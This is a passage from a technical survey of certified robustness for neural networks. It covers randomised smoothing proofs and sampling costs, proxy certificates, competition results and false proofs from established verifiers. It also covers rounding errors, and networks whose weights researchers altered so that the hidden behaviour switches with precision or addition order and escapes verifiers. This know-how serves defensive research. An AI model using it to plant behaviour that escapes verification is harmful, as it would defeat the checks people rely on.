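Lipschitz certification scales to the largest networks, but its bound, the product of the layer norms, usually becomes looser with every layer. If each of ten layers has a norm of 2, the bound is 1,024, even if no input change is amplified that much. The method therefore needs networks whose training kept these norms small. Murray finds that on three image models of this kind, most test images pass the check comfortably.

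Branch and bound runs out of time when the result depends on too many unstable ReLUs. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks trained to be easier to verify, with 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5.0%) timed out. Those timeouts alone would take about 35 days if run one after another.

The timeouts were frequent enough to obscure which network was better. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images and face changes of up to 2/255:

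| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy. The wider network has lower certified accuracy, but it could still be the more robust of the two if the guarantee holds in most of its tasks that timed out. At 8/255, fewer than 1.4% of the tasks timed out for either width, but certified accuracy was only about 35%.

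Kaulen turned these results into a competition benchmark of 60 instances, ten per network, and deliberately included three per network that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 (63.3%). SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, the same number as α,β-CROWN, but produced no proofs.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add another difficulty because they multiply computed values together and use softmax inside the network. Fixing the on/off state of every ReLU no longer makes the network linear, so each part still needs approximate bounds. The competition's two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their designers replaced one of the usual operations with a simpler one to help verifiers. The perturbation radius is 1/255, and the 200 instances exclude images that an attack could break or that simple bounds could certify. α,β-CROWN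 proved 123 within the limit of 100 seconds each and left 77 undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. No other tool contradicted these results, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, and ACT gave seven wrong answers on another benchmark, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

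## Statistical guarantees from randomised smoothing

Bounding and case analysis both work through a network layer by layer, so they scale poorly to large networks. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from how often it predicts each class. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee of this kind for Gaussian noise. However, the guarantee applies to a new classifier built around the network, and every certificate has a small chance of being false.

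### Voting on noisy copies

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. Gaussian noise ε of level σ is a list of independent random numbers, one per input value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f outputs most often when we add this noise to x:

**g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + ε) = c**

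Write p for the probability of the winning class. If p is above one half, g returns the same class for every x' with

**‖x' − x‖₂ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)**

Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The certified radius is about σ if the winning class gets 84% of the votes, and about 3.1σ if it gets 99.9%.

The noise is much larger than the attack. At σ = 0.5, it moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 in ℓ2 distance, while certified radii are around 1. Moving the centre of the noise by 1 changes the mix of noisy images only slightly, so the votes can't change much. A network trained only on clean images usually does badly on such noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images.

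The theorem holds for any f, whatever its size or design. The function can even include a step that cleans the image first. In 2018, attackers broke a defence that used a cleaning step, but this proof still holds because we count the votes after the cleaning. Some recent systems clean the image with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

### The worst classifier that fits the votes

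Suppose we know p and nothing else about f, and an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. Let A be the set of inputs that f assigns to the winning class. Noisy copies of x land in A with probability p, and we want to know how small that probability can be for noisy copies of x + δ.

At any point z, the density of the noisy copies after the attack, divided by the density before it, is

**exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )**

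This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. Points farthest in the opposite direction have the lowest ratios, so they lose the largest share of their probability. The worst possible A therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios, with just enough of them included that their total probability before the attack is p. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, proves that no other set with the same starting probability has a lower probability after the attack.

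The resulting A is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is perpendicular to δ and lies at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack moves the centre of the noise ‖δ‖ closer to this boundary, so the probability of the winning class falls to

**Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )**

The worst-case classifier's probability of returning the original class after the noise is shifted by δ is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. Every other classifier with the same p has at least this probability of returning that class, so the guarantee holds for all of them.

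The same argument shows that the bound is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. The classifier with the flat boundary is a possible f, and its smoothed version changes class as soon as the attack goes past the certified radius. Two earlier proofs for Gaussian noise gave smaller radii for the same votes.

For a particular network, the bound can still be very loose. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose input is a single number, for which the true radius is infinite but the certified radius is as close to zero as we like. For example, suppose σ = 1 and f outputs class B between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. At 0, class A gets 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is 0.1. But class B's share of the votes is largest at 0, so class A wins at every other point too.

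### 99,000 votes out of 100,000

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p by a method that overestimates p with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

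The second step needs fresh copies, because the class that won the first vote may have won partly by luck.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the candidate gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower bound on p is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is about 1.15. The allowance for sampling error reduces the radius only slightly, since p = 0.99 would give 1.16.

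The allowance matters more when the votes are nearly unanimous. Even if all n samples agree, the true p may be slightly below 1, and the best lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). This caps the radius:

| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

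Going from 100,000 to a million samples takes ten times as much computation and raises the cap by only 14%. The paper gives roughly 100,000 as the number of samples needed for a cap of 4σ, but its formula gives about 220,000. Certified accuracy suddenly drops to zero in the paper's results because of the cap. With σ = 0.12, no CIFAR-10 image had a certified radius of 0.5, because the cap was 0.46.

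The method assumes that all the votes against the candidate go to a single rival. With a separate upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up, the radius is

**(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))**

This version can certify a class that has less than half the votes. With p = 0.45 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.58σ, while the simpler method abstains. Cohen and colleagues use the simpler one because in their experiments most of the remaining votes usually went to one class.

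### Which classifier the certificate is about

The certificate covers only g, so the base classifier may still fail inside the certified radius. In the two-input network from the first section, class 1 fails to win exactly when x1 ≥ 0.8 and x2 ≤ −1.6. Under noise with σ = 1 around (0, 0), both conditions hold with probability 0.212 × 0.055, or about 0.012. Class 1 therefore gets 98.8% of the votes, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 2.27. The base network fails at (0.8, −1.6), which is 1.79 from the origin and so inside that radius.

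The point (0.9, −1.7) is 1.92 away, inside the certified radius of 2.27. The network f outputs class 2 there, but the smoothed classifier g outputs class 1, since noisy copies of the point produce class 2 only 29% of the time. The certificate applies only to g, so an engineer who certified g and then deployed f, perhaps to save computing time, would have no guarantee at this point. The output of g first changes at a distance of about 2.51, so the certified radius is fairly close to the true one.

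The error probability of 0.001 applies to each run of the procedure. Over 10,000 inputs, at most ten certificates are false on average. The actual number is probably lower, because an overestimate of p gives a false certificate only if f is close to the worst case. The error comes from the noise the defender draws, so an attacker can't increase the error probability by choosing a difficult input, provided the noise is fresh and the attacker can't predict it. However, the defender can increase the error probability by repeating a failed certification until it succeeds.

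False certificates slightly inflate the reported certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction but leave it out of their main results because it is small. With 99.9% confidence, a reported accuracy of 43% on 10,000 images becomes at least 42.8%, and 49% on 500 images becomes at least 48.0%. The correction covers only errors in certification. With 500 test images, the choice of images adds a further uncertainty of a few percentage points.

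We can compute the vote exactly for a few simple models, which removes the sampling error. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar training examples. It smooths the training data to protect against backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker plants in training examples to control later predictions. For neural networks, it has to train many models on noisy copies of the dataset and let them vote.

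### The prediction that actually runs

A deployed system can't compute g(x) either, so it has to estimate it from another vote. Cohen and colleagues use far fewer samples for this than for certification, and the system abstains if the top class doesn't clearly beat the runner-up. With 100 samples split between two classes and an error probability of 0.001, the system answers if the vote is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34. It returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most 0.001, but it can abstain much more often.

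On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 samples were on images that g would have classified wrongly, so they reduced accuracy only slightly.

An attacker can force abstentions without leaving the certified radius. In the example with 99,000 votes, an attack of size just under 1.15 may reduce p from 0.989 to barely more than one half. The ideal classifier g still returns the original class, as certified, but a vote of 100 samples is nearly even, so the system almost always abstains. Where an abstention would be harmful, the defender can certify a smaller radius within which p stays well above one half. By the formula from the proof, p stays above 0.8 for attacks of size up to 0.5 × (2.29 − 0.84), or about 0.72, and a vote of 100 samples then nearly always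 gives an answer.

### Accuracy and cost

Cohen and colleagues tested several noise levels in 2019. The table shows the best one for some of the radii:

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 61% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 43% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 1 | 14% | 47% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
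| ImageNet | 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers the accuracy on unaltered images. At the time, no other method with a proof worked on full-size ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, a small smoothed network also outperformed a network of the same design that used the strongest rival method, except at the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the rival's training method, which left many of the network's weights at zero.

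Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, so the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours. A prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds. Cullen and colleagues point out that the samples can run in parallel because they are independent, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report more recent ImageNet figures, all with σ = 0.5. They also quote a result for LipNeXt, a network designed for Lipschitz certification:

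| System | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 56.1% | 2,000 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 47.6% | 2,000 |
| Smoothed diffusion denoiser and vision transformer | 0.5 | 51.6% | 10,000 |
| Smoothed diffusion denoiser and vision transformer | 0.75 | 48.2% | 10,000 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 0.14 | 41.2% | 1 |

Smoothing certifies more images correctly here, but LipNeXt needs only one run and its guarantee has no sampling error. Smoothing certified the transformer's predictions at radius 0.5 on 68.4% of images, and about a quarter of those predictions were incorrect.

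*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and claims to certify nearly ten times as fast. It also reports far higher accuracy, such as 81% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3 with uniform noise, compared with 29% for an earlier method. However, the calculation passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, which isn't a bound. Unless the certificate accounts for the approximation error, these figures aren't comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues, so such a large improvement is a reason for caution.

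### Why large images are a problem

An ℓ2 ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d, where d is the number of input values. A certified ℓ2 radius of 1.15 therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 5/255 on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. On an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it gives less than 1/255.

Certifying 8/255 on the larger picture in this way would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius can be at most 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

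In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) study noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each of the d input values. For a large class of such noise, they prove that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, up to a constant. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so no other noise in the class can improve on it. For noise spread evenly over an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball, they show that the upper bound on the radius shrinks even faster, in proportion to 1/d.

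In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) work out how much noise is needed to certify a given ℓ∞ radius. For the noise to guarantee this robustness for every possible base classifier, its standard deviation must grow in proportion to √d on 99% of the pixels. They conclude that, because pixel values have a fixed range, the noise drowns out the image as d grows.

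Cohen and colleagues were more optimistic, because larger images can tolerate more noise. If we quadruple the width and height of a picture, we can average each block of 16 pixels and reduce the noise by a factor of four. The required noise also grows fourfold, so the effects would cancel if the extra pixels only repeated the same content. The 2019 results offer some support. At σ = 1, accuracy on unaltered images was 44% on ImageNet with 1,000 classes, close to the 47% on CIFAR-10 with 10. But σ = 1 is far below the 3.2 needed for 8/255.

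These results don't establish the same limit for ℓ2 certificates. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound on the certified ℓ2 radius with a factor of 5/√d, and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. But the bound multiplies this factor by the radius of a ball that contains about a share p of the noise. For Gaussian noise in high dimension, the ball's radius is close to σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ regardless of image size.

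All of these limits arise because the proof uses so little information about the classifier. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that if a proof uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise, no smoothing method can certify useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius above the order of 1/√d. This limits what we can prove from vote counts, so a smoothed classifier may be more robust than its certificate guarantees.

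A proof that uses more information about the base classifier can certify a larger radius. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions an algorithm that measures many more properties of the classifier but takes 100 times as long. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites methods that obtain larger radii by also using information about how the votes change near x. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists two other approaches, a second round of sampling and reducing the dimension of the input before adding noise. It also observes that few researchers had tried to solve the problem, compared with the amount of theory about it.

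### Guarantees that hold on average

Smoothing gives a guarantee for each input, with an error probability of 0.001 even for the most difficult one. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a cheaper, marginal guarantee, which limits the error rate averaged over many inputs. Their method, ProxC, replaces most of the sampling with a quick test called a proxy. For each clean input x, take the attacked version x' in B(x) for which a false approval is most likely. The guarantee is

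**average over x of the probability that the prediction for x' differs from that for x and the proxy approves x' ≤ α**

With α set at 5%, up to 500 of 10,000 attacked inputs could, on average, be approved despite a changed prediction, compared with ten false certificates for ordinary smoothing at an error probability of 0.001.

ProxC chooses the proxy's threshold in advance:

1. Collect a few hundred clean inputs, which don't need labels.
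2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each.
3. Add noise to each input once, and record the score that the base classifier gives to the predicted class.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which few enough of the uncertified inputs score above it.

For a new input, the system predicts a class by a vote over 50 noisy copies, then scores one more noisy copy. It approves the prediction if the score is above the threshold.

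Only uncertified inputs matter in the fourth step, because if smoothing certified the clean input, no attack within the radius can change its prediction, so an approval can't be false. On uncertified inputs, an attacker may also try to raise the chance of approval. The proxy adds random noise before it decides, so the argument about the worst classifier also applies to approvals. An attack of size r can raise the probability of approval from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ), and the same limit holds for the average over inputs.

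ProxC therefore uses a lower target rate on clean inputs. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a clean rate of 1.6% can rise to at most 5% under attack. With 500 calibration inputs, the proxy can then approve up to seven uncertified ones. At r = 0.75, the clean rate would have to be below 0.083% to keep the same 5% limit. Showing a rate that low takes about 1,200 calibration inputs, even if the proxy makes no mistakes. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500, so the basic version of the proxy had to reject everything.

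On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a radius of 0.14, the costs and results were:

| Method | Predictions approved | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if the proxy rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The paper also reports a 1,950-fold saving for the proxy alone, but counting the 50 runs that determine the class reduces this to 39-fold. The combined method approves 2.3% more of the images than smoothing does, exactly the share that the proxy approved without a smoothing certificate. At larger radii the proxy rejects more images, and at a radius of 0.5 the combined method is only 1.3 times as fast as smoothing.

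More computation during calibration improves the proxy. With 20,000 noisy copies of each of 400 calibration images, the proxy approved 49.8% of the smoothed transformer's predictions at radius 0.5, compared with 68.4% for full smoothing. The proxy also worked at radius 0.75. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested the method on a news classifier, where the noise deletes random words and the attacker inserts words. With up to two insertions, the proxy approved 45.2% of the predictions, compared with 77.9% for smoothing.

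The guarantee requires the clean calibration inputs and the clean future input to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same source meet this requirement. The received input can be an attacked version that looks nothing like the calibration data, as long as the clean input behind it came from the same source. If the source changes, for example because a camera is moved, the operator has to calibrate again.

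Even when the assumption holds, errors can be concentrated in some groups. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.12, the proxy approved uncertified inputs in 2.8% of all cases, but about 12% of approved cats and deer had no smoothing certificate, compared with about 4% of approved ships. The error rate also varies with the calibration set. With 500 calibration images and a radius of 0.25, it averaged 1.58% with a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points across sets, so some sets can produce a rate above the 1.6% target.

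Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method to check large datasets or to decide which inputs need the full certificate. It is poorly suited to attackers who choose the clean input themselves, like the phone thief Gilmer and colleagues describe. Such an attacker can keep submitting the kind of input on which the proxy makes most of its mistakes, and the average over ordinary inputs then gives no protection.

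## Whether the proof holds for the program that runs

A guarantee that a verifier reports as proved can still fail in use. Verifiers are large programs with bugs, so the result may be wrong about the network as a mathematical function. Even if the result is correct, the deployed program may compute a slightly different function because computers round numbers. Careful testing and checkable proofs reduce the verifier's errors, but even a flawless proof about the mathematical function doesn't establish that the guarantee holds for the deployed program.

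### False proofs from established verifiers

In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported a proof for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other participant could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver Marabou relied on. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) give this case as a reason for planting counterexamples in test networks.

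To plant a counterexample, they chose a random input and a point near a corner of the box around it. They then trained the network to give the wrong label at that point, by a small margin, and the right label at every other point that an attack could find. These two aims conflict, and each new round of attacks tended to undo earlier progress, so they kept the attack points from the last 300 rounds for training. They then ran a much stronger attack, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample that it or a second suite of attacks found. Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 survived.

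The surviving counterexamples are hard to find because the misclassified regions around them are tiny. In one network with a perturbation box of radius 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average only about 0.00026 from the planted counterexample. The networks also come with inputs that have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every guarantee in the collection is false.

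Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, some in several versions, with 100 seconds per case. These are the false proofs they found:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs | Planted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs | Average pooling | 10 | 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the inputs | Average pooling | 7 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on ReLUs | Average pooling | 10 | 20 |
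| NeuralSAT, splitting the inputs | Average pooling | 4 | 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh | 10 | 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 | 20 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they shared a bug. An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the average of the values in each window. Both tools computed their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if they use the same library.

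The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. The 2024 version of Marabou and the verifier PyRAT gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers. No tool gave a false proof on the 16 networks built only from ReLUs and fully connected or ordinary convolutional layers. All the errors involved less common kinds of layer, where developers have probably had less practice and fewer test cases.

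### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The competitions also provide evidence about wrong verdicts, but in 2025 the count depended heavily on what the organisers accepted as a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. They therefore scored the tools twice, first requiring an exact violation on the organisers' machine and then allowing an error of 0.000001.

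| Tool | Wrong results, exact check | Wrong results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

These counts include both false proofs and violations claimed without a valid counterexample, but the whole increase came from "proved" verdicts. SobolBox, for instance, had 1,122 accepted proofs under the exact check and 740 with the tolerance, and its wrong results rose by the same 382. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling, and its own description calls its "proved" answers high-confidence but unsound. α,β-CROWN had no wrong results under either rule.

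The larger numbers don't show that the extra verdicts were false. In the two-input network from the first section, the smallest margin on a square of radius ε is 0.8 − 0.5·ε. At ε = 1.599999 this is 0.0000005, which is positive, so the guarantee is true. Under a tolerance of 0.000001, the corner with the smallest margin would still count as a counterexample, and a verifier with a correct proof would lose points.

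Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the perturbation set, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes networks. If the output violates the postcondition, the counterexample overturns other tools' proofs. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full marks but the other tools' proofs stand, so two tools can give opposite answers and both earn points.

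Under these rules, Vibecheck and PyRAT had no wrong results, α,β-CROWN had one, nnenum had 58, and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation, had 955. A tool with no recorded errors may still have issued false proofs that nobody refuted. Because the rules changed, these counts can't be compared directly with those from 2025.

### A proof that a second program can check

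A second program could check a "proved" verdict if the verifier also produced a detailed enough proof. Zhou and colleagues mention a verifier by Isac and others (2022) that produces such proofs, but note that the method works only for that verifier. Both competition reports list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

The two-input network with ε = 1 shows what such a proof contains. The verifier assumes that the property fails, so that 0.8 + h1 − h2 ≤ 0, and derives a contradiction. The proof is a tree with one split, on the sign of x1, and two leaves. Each leaf lists some inequalities and a multiplier for each:

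| Leaf | Inequality | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 0 | 0.8 + h1 − x1 ≤ 0 | The property fails, and h2 = x1 | 1 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | x1 + 0.5·x2 − h1 ≤ 0 | A ReLU's output is never below its input | 1 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | −1 − x2 ≤ 0 | The square ends at x2 = −1 | 0.5 |
| x1 ≤ 0 | 0.8 + h1 ≤ 0 | The property fails, and h2 = 0 | 1 |
| x1 ≤ 0 | −h1 ≤ 0 | A ReLU's output is never negative | 1 |

In the leaf for x1 ≥ 0, multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves 0.3 ≤ 0. In the leaf for x1 ≤ 0, the sum is 0.8 ≤ 0. Both are impossible, so no counterexample exists. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

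A separate program, the checker, then has to confirm four things:

1. The cases at each split cover all the possibilities.
2. Each inequality follows from the network, the perturbation set, the negated property or the conditions of the case.
3. No multiplier is negative.
4. The weighted sum is impossible.

Checking the proof takes no search or optimisation, so the checker can be a short program that works in exact fractions. The verifier can find the multipliers with fast, rounded arithmetic. If rounding changed a multiplier from 0.5 to 0.49, the sum would be 0.31 + 0.01·x2 ≤ 0. Since x2 is at least −1, the left side is at least 0.3, so the inequality cannot hold and the checker can still accept the proof.

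The second step of such a checker would have caught the average-pooling bug if it had derived the layer's inequalities from the network file. If it had taken them from auto_LiRPA, it would have repeated the mistake.

### Shorter proofs, and the cost of storing them

Verifiers often produce longer proofs than necessary. The SMT search described earlier used three cases for the same guarantee, because it also split on the sign of x1 + 0.5·x2 when x1 was positive. The three inequalities listed for x1 ≥ 0 hold whatever that sign is, so both cases from the split can use them. Proof minimisation looks for such redundancies and would merge the two cases into one leaf.

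It also shows which assumptions a proof used. Neither leaf in the table uses the limits on x1 or the upper limit on x2, so the same proof covers every point with x2 ≥ −1, including points outside the square. The leaf for x1 ≤ 0 uses no limits, so a verifier that keeps it doesn't have to examine negative values of x1 again for this property, even with a larger perturbation set.

Storage becomes a problem for large searches. Suppose a network has 300 hidden ReLUs, like the ACAS Xu networks, and each contributes about four inequalities. A leaf may then need up to 1,200 multipliers, so a search that ends with a million leaves could produce 1.2 billion, or nearly 10 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Most multipliers may be zero, as in the small example, and the proof can leave those out, but the checker still has to visit every leaf.

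Producing proofs also restricts the verifier's design, because every technique that tightens a bound, such as a cutting plane, needs a justification that the checker can verify. For linear bounds this is easy in principle, since the slopes and β multipliers that α,β-CROWN adjusts already determine how to combine the inequalities. But the tool would have to save them for every part of the search and avoid any rounding in the final sum that the checker couldn't account for.

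The checker may itself contain a bug, but it can be small enough to prove correct in a theorem prover. Lipschitz certification suits this approach because the whole certificate is a few comparisons. Murray describes a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, who proved their program correct and made it compute in exact fractions. This removes programming errors and rounding from the certifier, but it also makes the preparation slow, taking tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. The verified program still issued false certificates, because its correctness theorem assumes that the network runs without rounding.

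### Rounding and the order of addition

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a limited number of significant binary digits. The common formats float32 and float64 keep 24 and 53 digits. The exact value of

**2^53 + 1 − 2^53**

is 1. In float64, a computer working from left to right gets 0, because 2^53 + 1 would need 54 digits and the result rounds back to 2^53. If it computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 instead, it gets 1. Precision matters in the same way, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in float32 and 1 in float64.

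A neural network's computation consists mostly of long sums, and software seldom fixes the order of addition. A graphics processor splits each sum into parts and adds them in parallel, and the split can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. Because the order affects rounding, one file of weights can define several slightly different functions. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations.

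Some verifiers do account for their own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the final range is certain to contain the exact output. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call this theoretical soundness. They define practical soundness as the stronger requirement that the range contain every output the deployed program can produce.

For the sum above, a verifier that computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 needs no rounding and gets a range containing only 1. This range is correct for the exact sum, but a deployed program that adds in the other order outputs 0, which lies outside it. A verifier that uses the program's order has to round 2^53 + 1 down to 2^53 for the lower bound and up to 2^53 + 2 for the upper bound. Its final range is 0 to 2, which contains both 0 and 1.

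Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the deployed program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the program may use any order, the proof doesn't cover a verifier that picks one. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't solve this, because for some sums another order gives an even lower result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, so covering every order exactly may be too slow for long sums.

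### Networks that respond to their environment

These differences are usually tiny for ordinary networks, but Szász and colleagues showed that someone who controls the weights can make them large. They modified an MNIST classifier so that it worked normally in some computing environments and gave wrong answers in others, depending on the precision or the order of addition. One version had 98.11% accuracy in float64 and 0.11% in float32. Another switched between these two accuracies on the same graphics processor, depending on whether the program handled one image at a time or ten.

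Such an attack changes the program and doesn't need to alter the input, so the usual perturbation set doesn't describe it. A verifier that analyses the mathematical network can certify the network's normal behaviour without checking the changed program's behaviour.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on four networks modified to contain hidden behaviour. In one network, the behaviour depended on precision, and all ten configurations missed it. In the other three, it depended on the order of addition. All ten configurations detected the easiest of these cases, four detected the middle one, and none detected the hardest. The researchers attribute the four detections of the middle case to luck, since nothing in those methods guarantees them.

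In the hardest case, none of the eight environments they tried triggered the hidden behaviour, so a certificate for any of those eight could have been true in practice. They still count it as a failure because, they argue, nobody can easily list every order of operations a complex system might use, and a practically sound verifier should cover them all. That is reasonable if the operator doesn't know how the network will run, but an operator who fixes the environment needs a proof only for that environment.

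Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, but they expect a usable one to need strong assumptions about deployment, such as a fixed order of operations. A proof that relies on such assumptions would have to specify the hardware and software along with the network, and an update to the hardware or software could invalidate it.

### False certificates from an exact certifier

Murray studied how rounding affects Lipschitz certification. One might expect this method to be safer because the Lipschitz constant L usually overstates how quickly the margin can fall, leaving some slack that might absorb rounding errors.

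He searched for counterexamples to certificates from Tobler and colleagues' verified program, on the three networks they had used, run in float32. He started from test images, moved towards the decision boundary, and looked for pairs of points on opposite sides of it where the program certified one of them. He stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network. The radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, so these false certificates have no practical importance, but they show that the slack doesn't always cover the rounding.

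He then tested real images at the radii that the networks' developers had used, which were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, all in ℓ2 distance. Both the certified image and the altered one had to have whole-number pixel values. An attack found no counterexample to any certificate. For these networks, the rounding errors are very small and most images pass the check comfortably, though the certifier does not measure the errors.

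An attacker can increase them. Murray changed the weights so that large constants appeared inside the network and cancelled out before the final scores. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect. In float32, neighbouring numbers close to a million are 1/16 apart, so adding a large constant to a small value loses most of the value's digits, and subtracting the constant later doesn't bring them back. The certifier saw practically the same network as before:

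| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Refuted certificates | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

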